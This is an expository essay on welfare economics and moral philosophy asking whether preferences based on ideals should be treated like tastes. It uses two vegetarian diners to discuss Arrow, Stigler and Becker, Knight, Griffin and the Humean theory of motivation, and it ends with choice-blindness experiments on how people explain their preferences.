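# Preferences Based on Ideals and the Practice of Taking Wants as Given

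## What does it mean to take a want as given?

Preference-satisfaction theory, also called the desire theory, is the view that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of their preferences. Welfare here means how well a person's life goes for them. Much of welfare economics, which judges policies and institutions by their effects on people's lives, rests on this view or a close relative. Economists who work this way usually take people's wants as given. They ask how well a policy satisfies those wants, without asking where the wants came from or whether there are good reasons for them. Critics have objected to this practice for about a century. One objection is that people hold some preferences for reasons and would drop those preferences if the reasons turned out to be bad.

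Suppose that two diners both refuse the beef and order lentils. One dislikes the taste of meat, while the other likes it well enough but thinks that killing animals for food is wrong. This difference doesn't matter to the kitchen. The first diner has a taste, a liking or disliking that rests on no judgement about whether its object is valuable. The second has an ideal, a general view of what is worth being, doing or bringing about, and she takes herself to have reasons for it. If she became convinced that cattle feel nothing, she might well order the steak next time, but the same discovery wouldn't change the first diner's order. May a theory of value treat the two refusals alike?

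### What a ranking leaves out

A preference here is an attitude that ranks one option above another. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote *x* R *y* to mean that a person either prefers *x* to *y* or is indifferent between them. He set two conditions on this relation. The first is that for any two options, *x* R *y* or *y* R *x*, so the person can compare every pair. If both hold, the person is indifferent. The second is that if *x* R *y* and *y* R *z*, then *x* R *z*, so the comparisons are consistent. A relation that meets both conditions is an ordering.

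A utility function represents an ordering by giving each option *x* a number *u*(*x*), so that *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) exactly when *x* R *y*. Both diners rank lentils above beef, so we can represent either diner's ordering with 2 for lentils and 1 for beef, or with 200 and −5, because only the order of the numbers matters. Arrow assumed that nobody can measure utility in any sense relevant to welfare economics, and that an ordering therefore describes a person's tastes completely.

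On this menu, then, the two diners have the same utility function, so it does not show the difference between them. Economists built utility functions of this kind to describe consistent choice, so the omission is not a fault in the mathematics. But these functions do not measure how well anyone's life is going, and anyone who reads them that way is adding a claim of their own.

### Preferences as evidence and preferences as the good itself

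The added claim comes in two versions, and *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) describes how economists moved from one to the other. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, held that the elements of welfare are states of consciousness. He wanted something a scientist could measure, so he proposed relating those states to sums of money, and he saw that he could do this only through people's desires and aversions. He therefore treated desires as evidence of welfare. Later welfare economists dropped the idea that value lies in states of mind and came to regard the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

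If preferences are only evidence of how people will feel, the first diner's refusal is good evidence that beef would spoil her evening. The second diner likes beef, so her refusal is poor evidence of that and is mainly evidence of what she believes about animals. She might feel guilty after eating it, but the guilt would come from that belief and would go away if she stopped holding it. An economist like Pigou therefore has a reason to treat the two refusals differently.

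If satisfaction constitutes welfare, that reason no longer applies. On the standard forms of the theory, as Heathwood explains, a desire is fulfilled if and only if the thing desired comes about, whether or not the person feels anything. Both diners wanted a meal without meat and got one. How much good it did them depends on how strongly they wanted it, and the second diner may well have wanted it more. To distinguish between them, a defender of the constitutive view has to restrict which preferences count and explain why the restriction excludes the ones it does.

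### Three things that "given" can mean

Taking a want as given can mean leaving it *unexplained*, as when someone records that a diner refuses beef without asking how she came to refuse it. It can also mean leaving the want *unassessed*, so that only the strength of her refusal determines how much it counts, whether her reasons are good, bad or missing. Or it can mean treating the want as *fixed*, assuming that neither argument nor her own reflection will change it.

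These are separate commitments, though the word "given" covers them all. A wholesaler predicting next month's beef orders, for example, needs to know what share of customers will refuse beef, but not why. His forecast doesn't imply that squeamish and principled refusals deserve equal weight in deciding what the law on slaughterhouses should be, or that the refusals would survive a good argument. He assumes only that few people will change their minds within the month, and he could assume this even if he campaigned for vegetarianism himself.

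Each of the other two can also hold without the rest. Officials at an election count votes without assessing the voters' reasons, but campaigns can still change minds and political scientists can still explain the result. A doctor may regard a patient's craving as fixed, have a full explanation of it and think it bad for him. So a person can accept that economics can leave wants unexplained without agreeing to anything about their worth or permanence. In the textbook *Price Theory*, accepting ends as given separates economics from psychology, which deals with how preferences form, and from ethics, which deals with evaluating them. On that description, preferences can be evaluated, though not within economics.

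### Why economists took wants as given

Milton Friedman defended the practice as a division of labour. *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, by Albert and Hahnel, quotes him as saying that economists have little to say about how wants form, which is a matter for psychologists, and that the economist's task is to trace the consequences of whatever wants there are. He adds that the abstraction must be justified by what it explains and predicts. As a defence of leaving wants unexplained, this is reasonable, because every science has to take something as its starting point.

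Albert and Hahnel accept Friedman's test and argue that the practice fails it once economists turn from predicting behaviour to comparing economic systems. They object that economic life itself shapes what people want. For example, someone who had piano lessons as a child is more likely to prefer classical concerts as an adult. They also report a question that the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker raised in 1971: what can we learn from the standard theorems on market efficiency, which assume fixed tastes, about an economy that changes people's tastes as it runs? If one arrangement of farms, shops and advertising produces people who love beef and another produces people who don't, each may do well at satisfying the wants it has produced, so we can't tell which is better by asking how well each satisfies the wants people have. Leaving wants unexplained is therefore a serious problem for someone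 evaluating economic systems in a case like this, though it is not a problem for the wholesaler.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, depart from the usual reading of the old maxim in their title, that there is no disputing about tastes. On that reading, they say, a dispute stops once it comes down to a difference in tastes, because rational persuasion can do no more. One may criticise a man for being inefficient in getting what he wants, but the wants themselves are taken as given. Others can punish even an adult's taste for arson, but they cannot argue him out of it. The philosopher James Griffin later criticised a similar view of desire, which he called the taste model.

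Stigler and Becker preferred another reading, in which tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, or differs between people, the economist should therefore look for a difference in prices or incomes rather than stop at "their tastes differ". Their main example is music. Alfred Marshall had said that people who hear a lot of good music acquire a stronger taste for it. Stigler and Becker supposed instead that a person has an unchanging utility function U(*M*, *Z*), where *M* is the appreciation of music and *Z* is everything else. A listener produces appreciation from hours of listening and a stock of skill, and past listening adds to the skill. As the skill grows, each hour yields more appreciation, so a unit of appreciation takes fewer hours. The listener therefore produces more of it, just as people buy more of a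 good when its price falls.

The idea is ingenious, and its authors acknowledged that it cannot be proved directly and that anyone could list phenomena it does not yet explain. They said economists should choose between the two readings by which yields more useful results. The thesis is therefore a recommendation about method. It keeps tastes fixed to explain more of what people do, which is nearly the opposite of Friedman's modesty.

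Suppose a diner gave up beef last year. An economist who followed Stigler and Becker would look for a change in prices or circumstances, such as better vegetarian restaurants nearby, a new skill at cooking lentils, or friends who make meals with beef awkward. Sometimes that explanation will be right. If an argument persuaded her to stop, the economist could still treat it as an addition to her knowledge and leave her utility function, U, unchanged. But that account leaves out whether the argument was any good, which is what she would want to discuss.

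At one point the paper also comes close to a judgement about welfare. Stigler and Becker note that a person who takes heroin while accurately foreseeing the consequences has greater utility than he would have if someone stopped him. If "utility" only represents his ranking of the options, this means only that he preferred taking heroin to not taking it. This is a reason to leave him alone only if we also assume that getting what he prefers is good for him, which the theory of prices does not establish.

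John Harsanyi, an economist who also wrote on ethics, openly defined what is good for a person by what that person wants. His philosophical principle of preference autonomy, which Heathwood quotes from a work of 1977, makes a person's "own wants and his own preferences" the final test of what is good or bad for that person. The principle is appealing because nobody else can overrule a diner about her own dinner by claiming to know better what a good life contains. But Harsanyi did not take every want as given, since he would first correct preferences for errors of fact and reasoning.

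Harsanyi's is the only one of these defences that bears directly on whether wants should go unassessed, and it is a moral argument. Friedman's defence and Stigler and Becker's are about what makes good economics. Someone could accept both and still think that the second diner's refusal should be treated differently from the first's.

### Arrow's tastes and values

At least one economist, Arrow, came close to recognizing the difference between the diners. He drew a similar distinction in the 1950 paper and again in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He wanted to know whether any acceptable rule could turn the orderings of individuals into one ordering for a whole society. These orderings rank "social states", which are complete descriptions of who consumes what, how much work each person does and what the community does collectively, including the statues it puts up. People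 may rank social states by any standard they like. Arrow called a person's ordering his *tastes* if it depends only on his own consumption, and his *values* if it also reflects his general standards of equity. In a footnote, he credits Friedman with stressing the distinction to him.

Arrow thought the line between tastes and values was far from sharp. A man may enjoy his neighbour's well-kept lawn almost exactly as he does his own, yet his feelings about the neighbour's lawn do not directly affect the market outcome. Arrow argued that the market responds only to tastes, while a judgement about what is best for society should draw on values. He also refused to dismiss any preference as none of a person's business. He pointed out that a householder's dislike of factory smoke over his garden is formally the same as his horror at the existence of heathens in Central Africa. Most people would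 count the first preference but not the second, but deciding which preferences count is itself a value judgement, and we cannot settle it by formal argument.

Arrow's distinction does not quite fit the diners, because it sorts preferences by whether they are about one's own consumption or the state of society at large. The second diner's refusal of the beef on her own plate concerns her own consumption, so it belongs to her tastes in Arrow's sense, and its effect on the market is one fewer steak sold. Only her wish that *other* people should stop eating animals belongs to her values, though she holds both preferences for the same reason. Arrow also allowed that a person's values might include standards of "pecuniary emulation", the wish to be richer than the neighbours, which need not rest on any view about what is worth wanting. So we cannot tell whether a preference is an ideal from whether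 it concerns only one's own consumption.

### Knight's objection

The most thorough early attack on taking wants as given came from an economist, Frank Knight. In *Ethics and the Economic Interpretation* (1922), he asked in what sense wants are data. He reasoned that a science needs a stable subject matter, or its statements will soon stop being true, and that wants are not stable. Other economists had already said this, usually when complaining about advertising, but Knight held that wants change and grow by nature. He wrote that an ordinary person chiefly wants "more, and better wants". People strive less for what they happen to like than for what they think they *ought* to like.

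This describes the second diner rather well. She may still want bacon when she smells it frying, but she is working towards no longer wanting it, so a record of her appetites alone would misrepresent her. It describes the first diner less well, though Knight would have included her, since he thought that people also cultivate their tastes.

Knight then argued that if ends are data, the only question left about anyone's conduct is whether it uses the available means efficiently. That is an economic question, so ethics becomes part of economics. Criticising an end requires a standard, but that standard is another end and therefore also a datum. We can only note that the two ends conflict and work out which to give up, which is again economics. Knight thought this conclusion was false to what people mean by "ought". Ethics, if there is such a thing, therefore needs standards that are more than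 data. He compared criticising values to criticising literature, in that neither has rules beyond using good judgement, yet some opinions are better than others.

Knight presented his account of wanting as plain fact, but his evidence was Faust, William James's relief at leaving Chautauqua (a wholesome lakeside resort), and his own impression of the man in the street. Even if wants grow, it doesn't follow that nobody can treat them as given, since foresters measure trees that are still growing. Knight partly conceded this when he allowed that people act, for the time being, more or less as if they had a definite end, which is all the wholesaler needs. He compared them to a chess player who behaves as though capturing pieces were the point of life.

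His objection is stronger against the claim that wants are fixed. The chess player knows that winning is only a provisional end, and the second diner knows that her refusal depends on her reasons. Anyone who treats such a want as fixed attributes to the person an attitude she does not have. Knight died in 1972, five years before Stigler and Becker's paper appeared, but Emmett later imitated his style in *De gustibus est disputandum* to write the reply he might have made.

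### Barry's two kinds of principle

Political theorists took their vocabulary for this from Brian Barry's *Political Argument* (1965), which divides the principles that people appeal to in politics into want-regarding and ideal-regarding ones. Weale (2010), in the memoir *Brian Michael Barry*, explains that people making a want-regarding argument take wants as given and favour the policies that satisfy them as far as possible, sometimes within limits set by a rule about fair distribution. In an ideal-regarding argument, someone holds that a certain state of society is desirable whatever people want.

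Weale's examples come from race relations. A principle of non-discrimination is want-regarding, because it requires that skin colour not affect people's chance of getting what they want. The view that it is good in itself for different races to mix is ideal-regarding. If members of two groups were free to mix and none of them wanted to, their separation would be objectionable only on the ideal-regarding view.

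Barry's terms apply to principles, but they are easily mistaken for descriptions of the people whose wants are in question. Suppose that a town council using only want-regarding principles has to decide whether school canteens should serve meat. It can still take the second diner into account by recording that she wants the canteens to stop, and how strongly, and weighing that against the wants of the children who like sausages. This treats her ideal as one more want. But in her letter to the council she was making an argument, not reporting a want. She argued that the killing is wrong, and would be just as wrong if she and everyone else in town were perfectly happy with it.

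## How does a preference based on an ideal differ from a taste?

The second diner objects to the killing because she thinks it is wrong. Someone might reply that if the killing is wrong at all, it is wrong only because people like her object to it. James Griffin's *Against the Taste Model* (1991) is about which comes first, the wanting or the value.

### Pears and accomplishment

Griffin describes two models of the relation between desire and value. On the perception model, people desire a thing because it is valuable and they judge it worth having. On the taste model, our biology and psychology lead us to want certain things, and our wanting them makes them valuable.

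Suppose someone prefers teaching to banking. On the perception model, she has already judged how valuable each career is, and her preference follows from that ranking. Griffin calls this kind of preference derivative. On the taste model, her preference is basic: she simply wants to teach more, without having first ranked the careers by value.

Hume applied the taste model to every kind of value, because he thought that people can use reason only to learn the facts and that all motivation comes from how they respond to them. Kant rejected the model for morality but, on Griffin's reading, kept it for happiness, because he thought that what makes people happy depends on inclinations that come from their birth, their parents and their times. Griffin finds the same compromise in John Rawls and in much of the philosophy of his own day. A philosopher who accepts this compromise can agree that a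 moral objection to killing animals is more than a taste, and still say that everything people want for their own lives is like a liking for pears. Griffin therefore takes his main counterexample from outside morality.

He grants that the taste model fits his preference for pears over apples fairly well. He wants both, but he values eating a pear more because he prefers the flavour. It would be far-fetched to say that he had detected more of some property called good taste in pears. Someone else may prefer apples without having missed anything, so neither of them is open to criticism. In this case, the desire largely explains the value.

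Griffin uses "accomplishment" in a narrower sense than success, to mean what gives a life weight or substance, so that the person has not wasted it. He imagines a carefree man who has never thought of doing anything in particular with his life. The man meets a person whose accomplishments make her life seem satisfying in a way that his is not, and he begins to wonder what she has that he lacks. It can't just be success in achieving her goals, because some people set themselves targets and hit them for the pleasure of winning. It can't be the difficulty of what she did either, because swallowing more goldfish than anyone else may get a person into the record books but lacks the worth that accomplishment involves. Developing and using one's skills is usually satisfying, but that isn't accomplishment either.

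Unlike someone choosing between apples and pears, the carefree man is trying to find out what is worth wanting, and he could get it wrong. Griffin thinks that anyone who sees no value in accomplishment has failed to understand something, but he doesn't think that everyone ought to pursue it. Ambition makes a few people so anxious that they are better off without it. On his account, accomplishment is still a value for these people, but it conflicts with other values.

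Griffin also resists the perception model of accomplishment. On that model, a person first recognizes some fact neutrally and then forms a desire, but Griffin can't find the neutral stage. To pick out accomplishment at all, a person has to use terms such as "weight" and "substance", and anyone who sees a thing in those terms already sees it as important. Seeing it as important, he thinks, already involves some desire for it, so the desire doesn't come after the understanding. It doesn't come before it either, because the person desires the thing as understood in that way. Griffin concludes that Hume was wrong to treat understanding and desire as separate existences. He is inclined to place accomplishment somewhere between the two models, though he claims only to have got beyond the taste model.

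The weakest step here is from seeing that something is important to desiring it. A depressed woman may see clearly that finishing her book would be an accomplishment, yet have no desire to finish it or to do anything else. Griffin could answer that she understands its importance only because it used to move her. That is plausible for some people, but it makes the link between seeing value and wanting looser than his argument against the perception model requires. His case against the taste model is safer because it requires only that the carefree man can be mistaken about what is worth wanting.

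### Where people find their reasons

In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) held that having a desire is "hardly ever" what gives a person a reason to act. People find their reasons in what they think makes the thing they want desirable. Suppose Scanlon would very much want to learn French if he fully appreciated how speaking it well would change his life. He then probably has a reason to learn it, but he asks what part the desire plays in making this so. The books he could read and the people he could talk to seem to be reason enough.

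In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Warren Quinn imagined a man in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear anything, and he has no other purpose in turning them on. Quinn doubted that this state gives the man any reason to turn on the next radio, and it is hard to disagree. A defender of the taste model may fairly object that the man has a mechanical urge, not a desire, but must then say what a desire has that the urge lacks. The obvious answer is that someone who desires a thing sees something good in it, and this is a step towards the perception model.

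In Griffin's more everyday example, he may want to walk home without stepping on a crack in the pavement, but wanting to do this doesn't make it valuable. It might be fun or relieve the boredom of the walk, and failing might annoy him slightly. But anyone can recognise fun and relief from boredom as good, and without them he would be in the same position as the man with the radios. Brandom (2011), in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?*, recalls Elizabeth Anscombe's similar view that a person who answers "I just wanted to, that's all" has not offered a reason.

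These arguments count against the taste model, but they don't yet separate tastes from ideals. If we ask the first diner why she is having lentils, she won't cite her desire for them. She will say that beef tastes horrible, so she too points to a feature of the food. But this feature depends on her, and if her palate changed she would lose her reason. The second diner's reason is that someone killed the animal, which would still be true if she stopped minding. Pears may also support the taste model less than Griffin allows. The pear is better for him because he will enjoy it more, and enjoying something is different from wanting it.

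Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, describes deliberation in a way that fits both diners. A person who deliberates considers premises that support one option over the others. Some premises present the option as desirable, perhaps because it would be fun, fair to other people, or safe, and others present it as something the person can do. People don't do this every time. Someone driving home usually relies on habit, but deliberation keeps what Pettit calls standby control, so a driver who takes a wrong turn will notice and start to think. Both diners may have ordered lentils out of habit for years. If the waiter now mentions that the kitchen cooks them in beef stock, but too little to taste, the second diner will start to think about ordering something else, while the first has no need to.

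Neither diner is asking which dish would best satisfy her preferences. Pettit (2006), in *Preference, deliberation and satisfaction*, concluded that people deciding what to do should not normally focus on what will bring them the most preference-satisfaction, and he said the same of governments. He began from Amartya Sen's point that satisfying the preference a choice reveals need not leave the person better off. He fitted this point into an account of deliberation that he had worked out with Michael Smith in 1990. On that account, roughly, a person's desires move her to act while her attention is on the options.

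The word "normally" leaves room for exceptions. A smoker planning a long flight has to allow for the craving she will have, and the second diner may stay away from a barbecue because the smell would tempt her. But both are treating a desire as a fact to plan around. Someone whose aim was to have satisfied preferences could achieve it by getting rid of those that are hard to satisfy. If a pill could end the second diner's objection to meat, she could take it and be content in a steakhouse. But she would refuse it, because her aim is to keep animals from being killed, and the pill wouldn't help with that.

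Charles Taylor calls the kind of judgement the second diner makes about her own wants "strong evaluation". Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, treats this as Taylor's central concept. In essays he collected in 1985, Taylor contrasted the strong evaluator with the "simple weigher", who compares desires only by how much he wants their objects. A simple weigher might skip the bacon because he would rather save his appetite for lunch. A strong evaluator ranks the desires themselves as higher or lower, noble or base, and may think a desire unworthy however strongly she feels it. The second diner thinks of her appetite for bacon this way. Taylor held that all human beings make such evaluations, and that these evaluations define who a person is.

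Strong evaluations and ideals overlap but are not quite the same. Someone may think keeping a garden is well worth doing without thinking people who neglect theirs are base. Taylor also thought strong evaluators have a depth and articulacy that simple weighers lack, but a person with an ideal may be able to say little more than "it isn't right".

Brandom offers a less demanding version of the idea, asking whether value only measures preference or is also a standard for it. Suppose the second diner gives in one morning and eats the bacon. If value only measures what people choose, then that morning she simply valued bacon more than abstaining. If value is also a standard, her choice failed to meet it, and she will see it that way herself. On the view Brandom calls minimal Kantianism, the commitments that supply the standard need not have a rational foundation, since people may simply find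 themselves with some of them. Even a bad ideal can therefore guide and correct someone's choices.

### Telling ideals from tastes

One way to test what a preference rests on is to ask whether it would lapse if the person gave up a belief about value. The second diner's refusal would probably lapse if she stopped thinking the killing wrong, while the first diner has no such belief to give up. The belief must be about value because many tastes depend on beliefs about fact. The first diner would send back a stew she thought was beef and happily eat it once she learned it was mushroom, but her dislike of beef would not change.

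A preference based on an ideal can become a taste over time. Someone who gives up meat on principle at twenty may find its smell revolting by fifty. If she then stopped believing in the principle, she would still refuse beef because it disgusts her. She may not realize this, since people are not always good judges of why they want what they want.

Another difference is that people with opposing ideals disagree, while people with opposite tastes merely differ. If the first diner's brother loves steak, they have nothing to settle. If the second diner's brother thinks there is nothing wrong with slaughter, their views can't both be correct. Even someone who doubts that there are truths in ethics has to explain why these two offer each other evidence and why one of them sometimes gives way.

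However, people who choose differently need not disagree. One woman may give her life to medicine and another to the cello, each because of an ideal, and each may think the other's life just as worthwhile. Some philosophers conclude that such pursuits are valuable only from the point of view of the people who take them up. Griffin mentions Thomas Nagel's version of this view and considers mountaineering and playing the piano as examples. He doubts that there are any such values, because he thinks that to see something as valuable, one has to see it as an instance of something any normal human being could find valuable. If he is right, a climber and a pianist can each see what is good in the other's pursuit without wanting to take it up. So to find out whether the doctor and the cellist disagree, we should ask each whether the other's work is worth doing, not whether she would choose it herself.

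The best test is whether the person wants the preference satisfied even at a time when she will no longer have it. If the first diner woke up tomorrow liking beef, she wouldn't want anyone to hold her to lentils. She might even take a pill that made her like beef, since it would make eating out easier. The second diner would want her present preference satisfied even after she had lost it. Derek Parfit gives a similar example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He therefore signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to.

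But it matters how the ideal is lost. The Russian is guarding against losing his ideals to comfort and middle age. If he came to believe, on good evidence, that the gift would ruin the peasants, he would presumably want to revoke it, and he might regret having tied his wife's hands. Likewise, the second diner wants her refusal to outlast a pill or a slow loss of interest, but not a good argument against it. The answer is also the same for a few preferences that don't rest on any ideal. For instance, a man may want his family to scatter his ashes at sea after his death, when he will no longer want anything. It is therefore best to ask all three questions.

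### The Humean reply

A Humean holds that beliefs and desires are separate states and that no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989) opens with three claims that each seem plausible: moral judgements express beliefs; anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has a motivating reason to act on it, though other reasons may outweigh it; and motivating reasons consist partly of desires. These claims can't all be true if, as Humeans say, no belief is necessarily connected with a desire. The second diner illustrates the problem. Her judgement that killing is wrong looks like a belief, yet it keeps her from eating something she would enjoy, which on the Humean view requires a desire.

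The simplest Humean answer is that she had a very general desire all along, perhaps that no creature should suffer for someone's dinner. She also believes that cattle suffer, and together the desire and the belief lead her to refuse beef, just as wanting to stay dry and expecting rain lead people to carry umbrellas. If she learns that cattle feel nothing, she stops refusing beef for the same reason that people leave their umbrellas at home when the sky is clear. On this account, an ideal is a broad desire that combines with many beliefs to govern many choices, and when a person seems to revise her ideal, she is revising those beliefs.

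This reply has much in its favour. It explains how a discovery about nervous systems can change what someone orders, and why two vegetarians with the same ideal may disagree about eating oysters. It also easily explains the case of the depressed woman, who still has her beliefs about accomplishment but has lost the desire. Scanlon's point about reasons does not refute it, because a person can act from a desire without thinking about it. Pettit and Smith's account gives desire this role, and Smith is a Humean about motivation.

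It has more trouble with changes of mind about the general desire itself. Suppose that the second diner objects only to suffering, and that a nearby farm begins to raise cattle in comfort and kill them painlessly. Her desire and her beliefs no longer give her a reason to refuse the farm's beef, so she starts eating it. Then a friend points out that a painless death still deprives the animal of years it would have enjoyed, and that she would never accept "it was painless" as an excuse for killing a healthy dog. She is persuaded and stops again. She has changed her mind about what is worth objecting to without learning anything new about the farm, since she already knew that dead cattle have no future.

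A Humean can say that she must already have had a more general desire, perhaps that no creature should lose a life worth living, and that her friend only showed her what it implied. Her feelings about dogs suggest this might be true. But if the Humean supplies a broader desire after every change of mind, nothing she did could count against the theory. Stigler and Becker's unchanging utility function is protected from counterevidence in the same way. The broadest such desire, general enough to survive every possible change of mind, would be a desire to do whatever is worth doing and avoid whatever is wrong. The village butcher may have that desire too. He and the second diner would then differ only in their beliefs about what is worth doing and what is wrong, which is close to what the perception model claimed.

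The Humean does better to give up the hidden desire and accept that an argument, or meeting someone admirable, can cause a new desire. Griffin's carefree man meets the accomplished woman and begins to want something he never wanted before. This explains the change but not why he should consider it an improvement, and people who revise their ideals usually think they have corrected a mistake. Griffin raises this objection against Simon Blackburn, who borrowed Hume's example of a young man who prefers Ovid's tender, amorous images and an older man who prefers Tacitus's wisdom. Blackburn proposed that each man's sensibility would improve if he gave weight to the other's. Griffin asks what would make the result better and not merely different. The two men's attitudes might change in different ways, or stay as they were, and Blackburn doesn't explain how to judge the outcome.

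Some Humeans, including David Lewis, give a partial answer by saying that to value something is to desire to desire it. The second diner wants bacon but doesn't want to want it, so losing the appetite would be an improvement by a standard of her own. This explains her struggle with bacon well, but it explains the conversation with her friend less well, because what she wanted to want changed too. As she sees it, her friend showed her that she had been wrong about killing, not that she had fallen short of her own wishes about herself.

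The Humean theory is a good account of what moves people and of revisions that depend on matters of fact. It can explain a change of mind about ends as a mere change, but explaining it as the correction of a mistake seems to require beliefs about value. A Humean who rejects this conclusion still has to allow that the friend's argument could change the second diner's order but not the first's. So anyone who wants to treat the two refusals alike needs a further argument.

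### A trained liking for difficult music

Many preferences fall somewhere between a liking for pears and an objection to killing. Imagine a woman who at first found Bartók's string quartets ugly. She kept listening because friends whose judgement she trusted said they were worth the trouble, and ten years later she loves them. Stigler and Becker would attribute this to her growing skill as a listener. Her skill did grow, but part of it is noticing what is good in the music, and she would never have acquired it without believing there was something good to notice.

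If she came to think the quartets had no merit, she would enjoy them less, though she might still like the sound. She disagrees with a neighbour who calls them noise, because she thinks he isn't hearing what is there. But if someone hears all of it and still prefers Schubert, the two of them may merely have different preferences. If she expected to stop caring for Bartók, she wouldn't want to keep buying tickets, but she might be sorry in advance about what she would be missing.

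Griffin allows for cases like hers. He says that his preference for pears is not open to criticism, but that other tastes might be if the person lacks discrimination, experience or attention. He also considers someone who enjoys a wine more than he does because they have a trained palate, and notes that he could train his own to match. G. A. Cohen later called tastes that involve a judgement of their object's worth "judgemental", and argued about who should pay for them.

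Every preference is an evaluation in a thin sense, and the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them all as subjective comparative evaluations. But someone who ranks pears above apples need not think that pears are better in any way that an apple-eater has overlooked. Judging that the quartets are good differs in kind from liking how they sound. Other people can contradict the judgement or ask what supports it, and the listener's liking doesn't turn into a judgement however strong it grows. A preference can rest on both, though, so the difference between preferences is one of degree. Griffin expects many cases in which neither desire nor understanding dominates.

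We might try to measure how much of a preference rests on a judgement. Suppose the woman would pay £40 to hear the quartets, but only £15 if she stopped believing they were any good. Then £25 of her preference seems to rest on the judgement and the rest on taste. This is a rough guide at best, because much of what she enjoys is hearing how well Bartók put the music together. That pleasure seems to belong with her tastes, but she couldn't have it without the judgement. The two diners' preferences are simpler than hers, and simpler than those of most people who refuse beef. A real vegetarian may object to slaughter, dislike gristle and have forgotten how to cook a steak, and she may not know which of these would be enough on its own to stop her eating beef.

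## Do people's reasons and ideals work as the theories suppose?

Some vegetarians don't know which of their reasons keeps them off beef. Psychologists have raised the more awkward possibility that people often prefer something first and find their reasons later, when someone asks. If the second diner's argument about killing were such an afterthought, refuting it wouldn't change what she ordered, and her refusal would be closer to a taste than she thinks.

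### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test how well people know their own reasons. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some trials, asked why the participant had chosen it. On three trials, the experimenter used a concealed second card to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

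Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Adding the swaps they mentioned afterwards brought the figure to no more than 26%. They noticed more when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but they did no better when the two faces looked very different. After most of the swaps, they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected seconds earlier. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations of real choices.

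Some participants mentioned a feature that only the second face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. That feature can't have led to their choice, so people sometimes give reasons that played no part in what they chose. A few participants instead praised a feature of the face they had originally picked, such as a smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues also mention a more radical reading, on which people normally make up their reasons and a truthful report is what needs proving. The experiment doesn't establish this, because people can invent some reasons without normally doing so. The safer conclusion is that listeners can't tell invented reasons from real ones by how sure the speaker sounds.

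A preference between two strangers' faces is also much like Griffin's preference for pears. Participants may have simply liked one face more and looked for something to say only because the experimenter asked.

### Reversed moral opinions

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip stuck there and exposed a new set of statements underneath, some of them reversed. Someone who had marked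 8 beside a ban on monitoring now saw an 8 beside a statement permitting it. The experimenters then asked each participant to read aloud and explain three answers, two of them to reversed statements.

People did better than they had with faces, correcting a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued so clearly for the opposite of their original opinion that three raters, who did not know the original, all placed them on the reversed side. An undetected reversal moved the participant's rating by 4.4 points on average, and participants missed 31% of the reversals even where they had marked 1 or 9, the ends of the scale.

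This should trouble anyone who thinks that people hold their moral opinions for reasons. If certain considerations led someone to oppose monitoring, she ought to notice when her survey shows her supporting it. Part of the explanation may be that most of these questions have arguments on both sides. A woman who opposes monitoring may still think that it would help to catch terrorists. When the survey shows her in favour, she can cite this as a reason she accepts, even though it didn't decide her answer the first time. That would explain why participants found arguments so quickly. It works less well for those who had marked 1 or 9, since they had apparently thought the question was one-sided.

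Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that an opinion people can lose this easily was never a real one, because about half of all Swedes would then have no opinions on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They also found that participants who gave more extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal, but those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were not.

But someone can mark 9 beside a statement she has never thought about, so an extreme rating doesn't always reflect a settled ideal. The second diner has refused beef at hundreds of meals, argued about it with her brother and written to the council, so an answer altered with a strip of paper would conflict with much that she remembers. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study that fits this, in which people who had answered questions about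 their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost every change to their answers.

Religious convictions are a harder case, because many people live by them. *I once was blind* (McKay, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good in the world. A substantial share of participants endorsed and justified the reverse of what they had said. Religious participants were no less likely than atheists to notice the reversal, but the trick clearly worked on questions that matter a great deal to some people. A churchgoer may be unsure about the afterlife and have other convictions that no survey could reverse. Still, these results count somewhat against the reasonable expectation that settled ideals are harder to reverse than survey answers.

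### Did the participants really fail to notice?

Grassi and colleagues doubt that most people in these experiments failed to notice the swaps. They ran the task on a computer, which swapped the pictures on 8 of 30 trials, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs and reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When shown all the pairs again afterwards, they identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at the swaps whether or not they reported them. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

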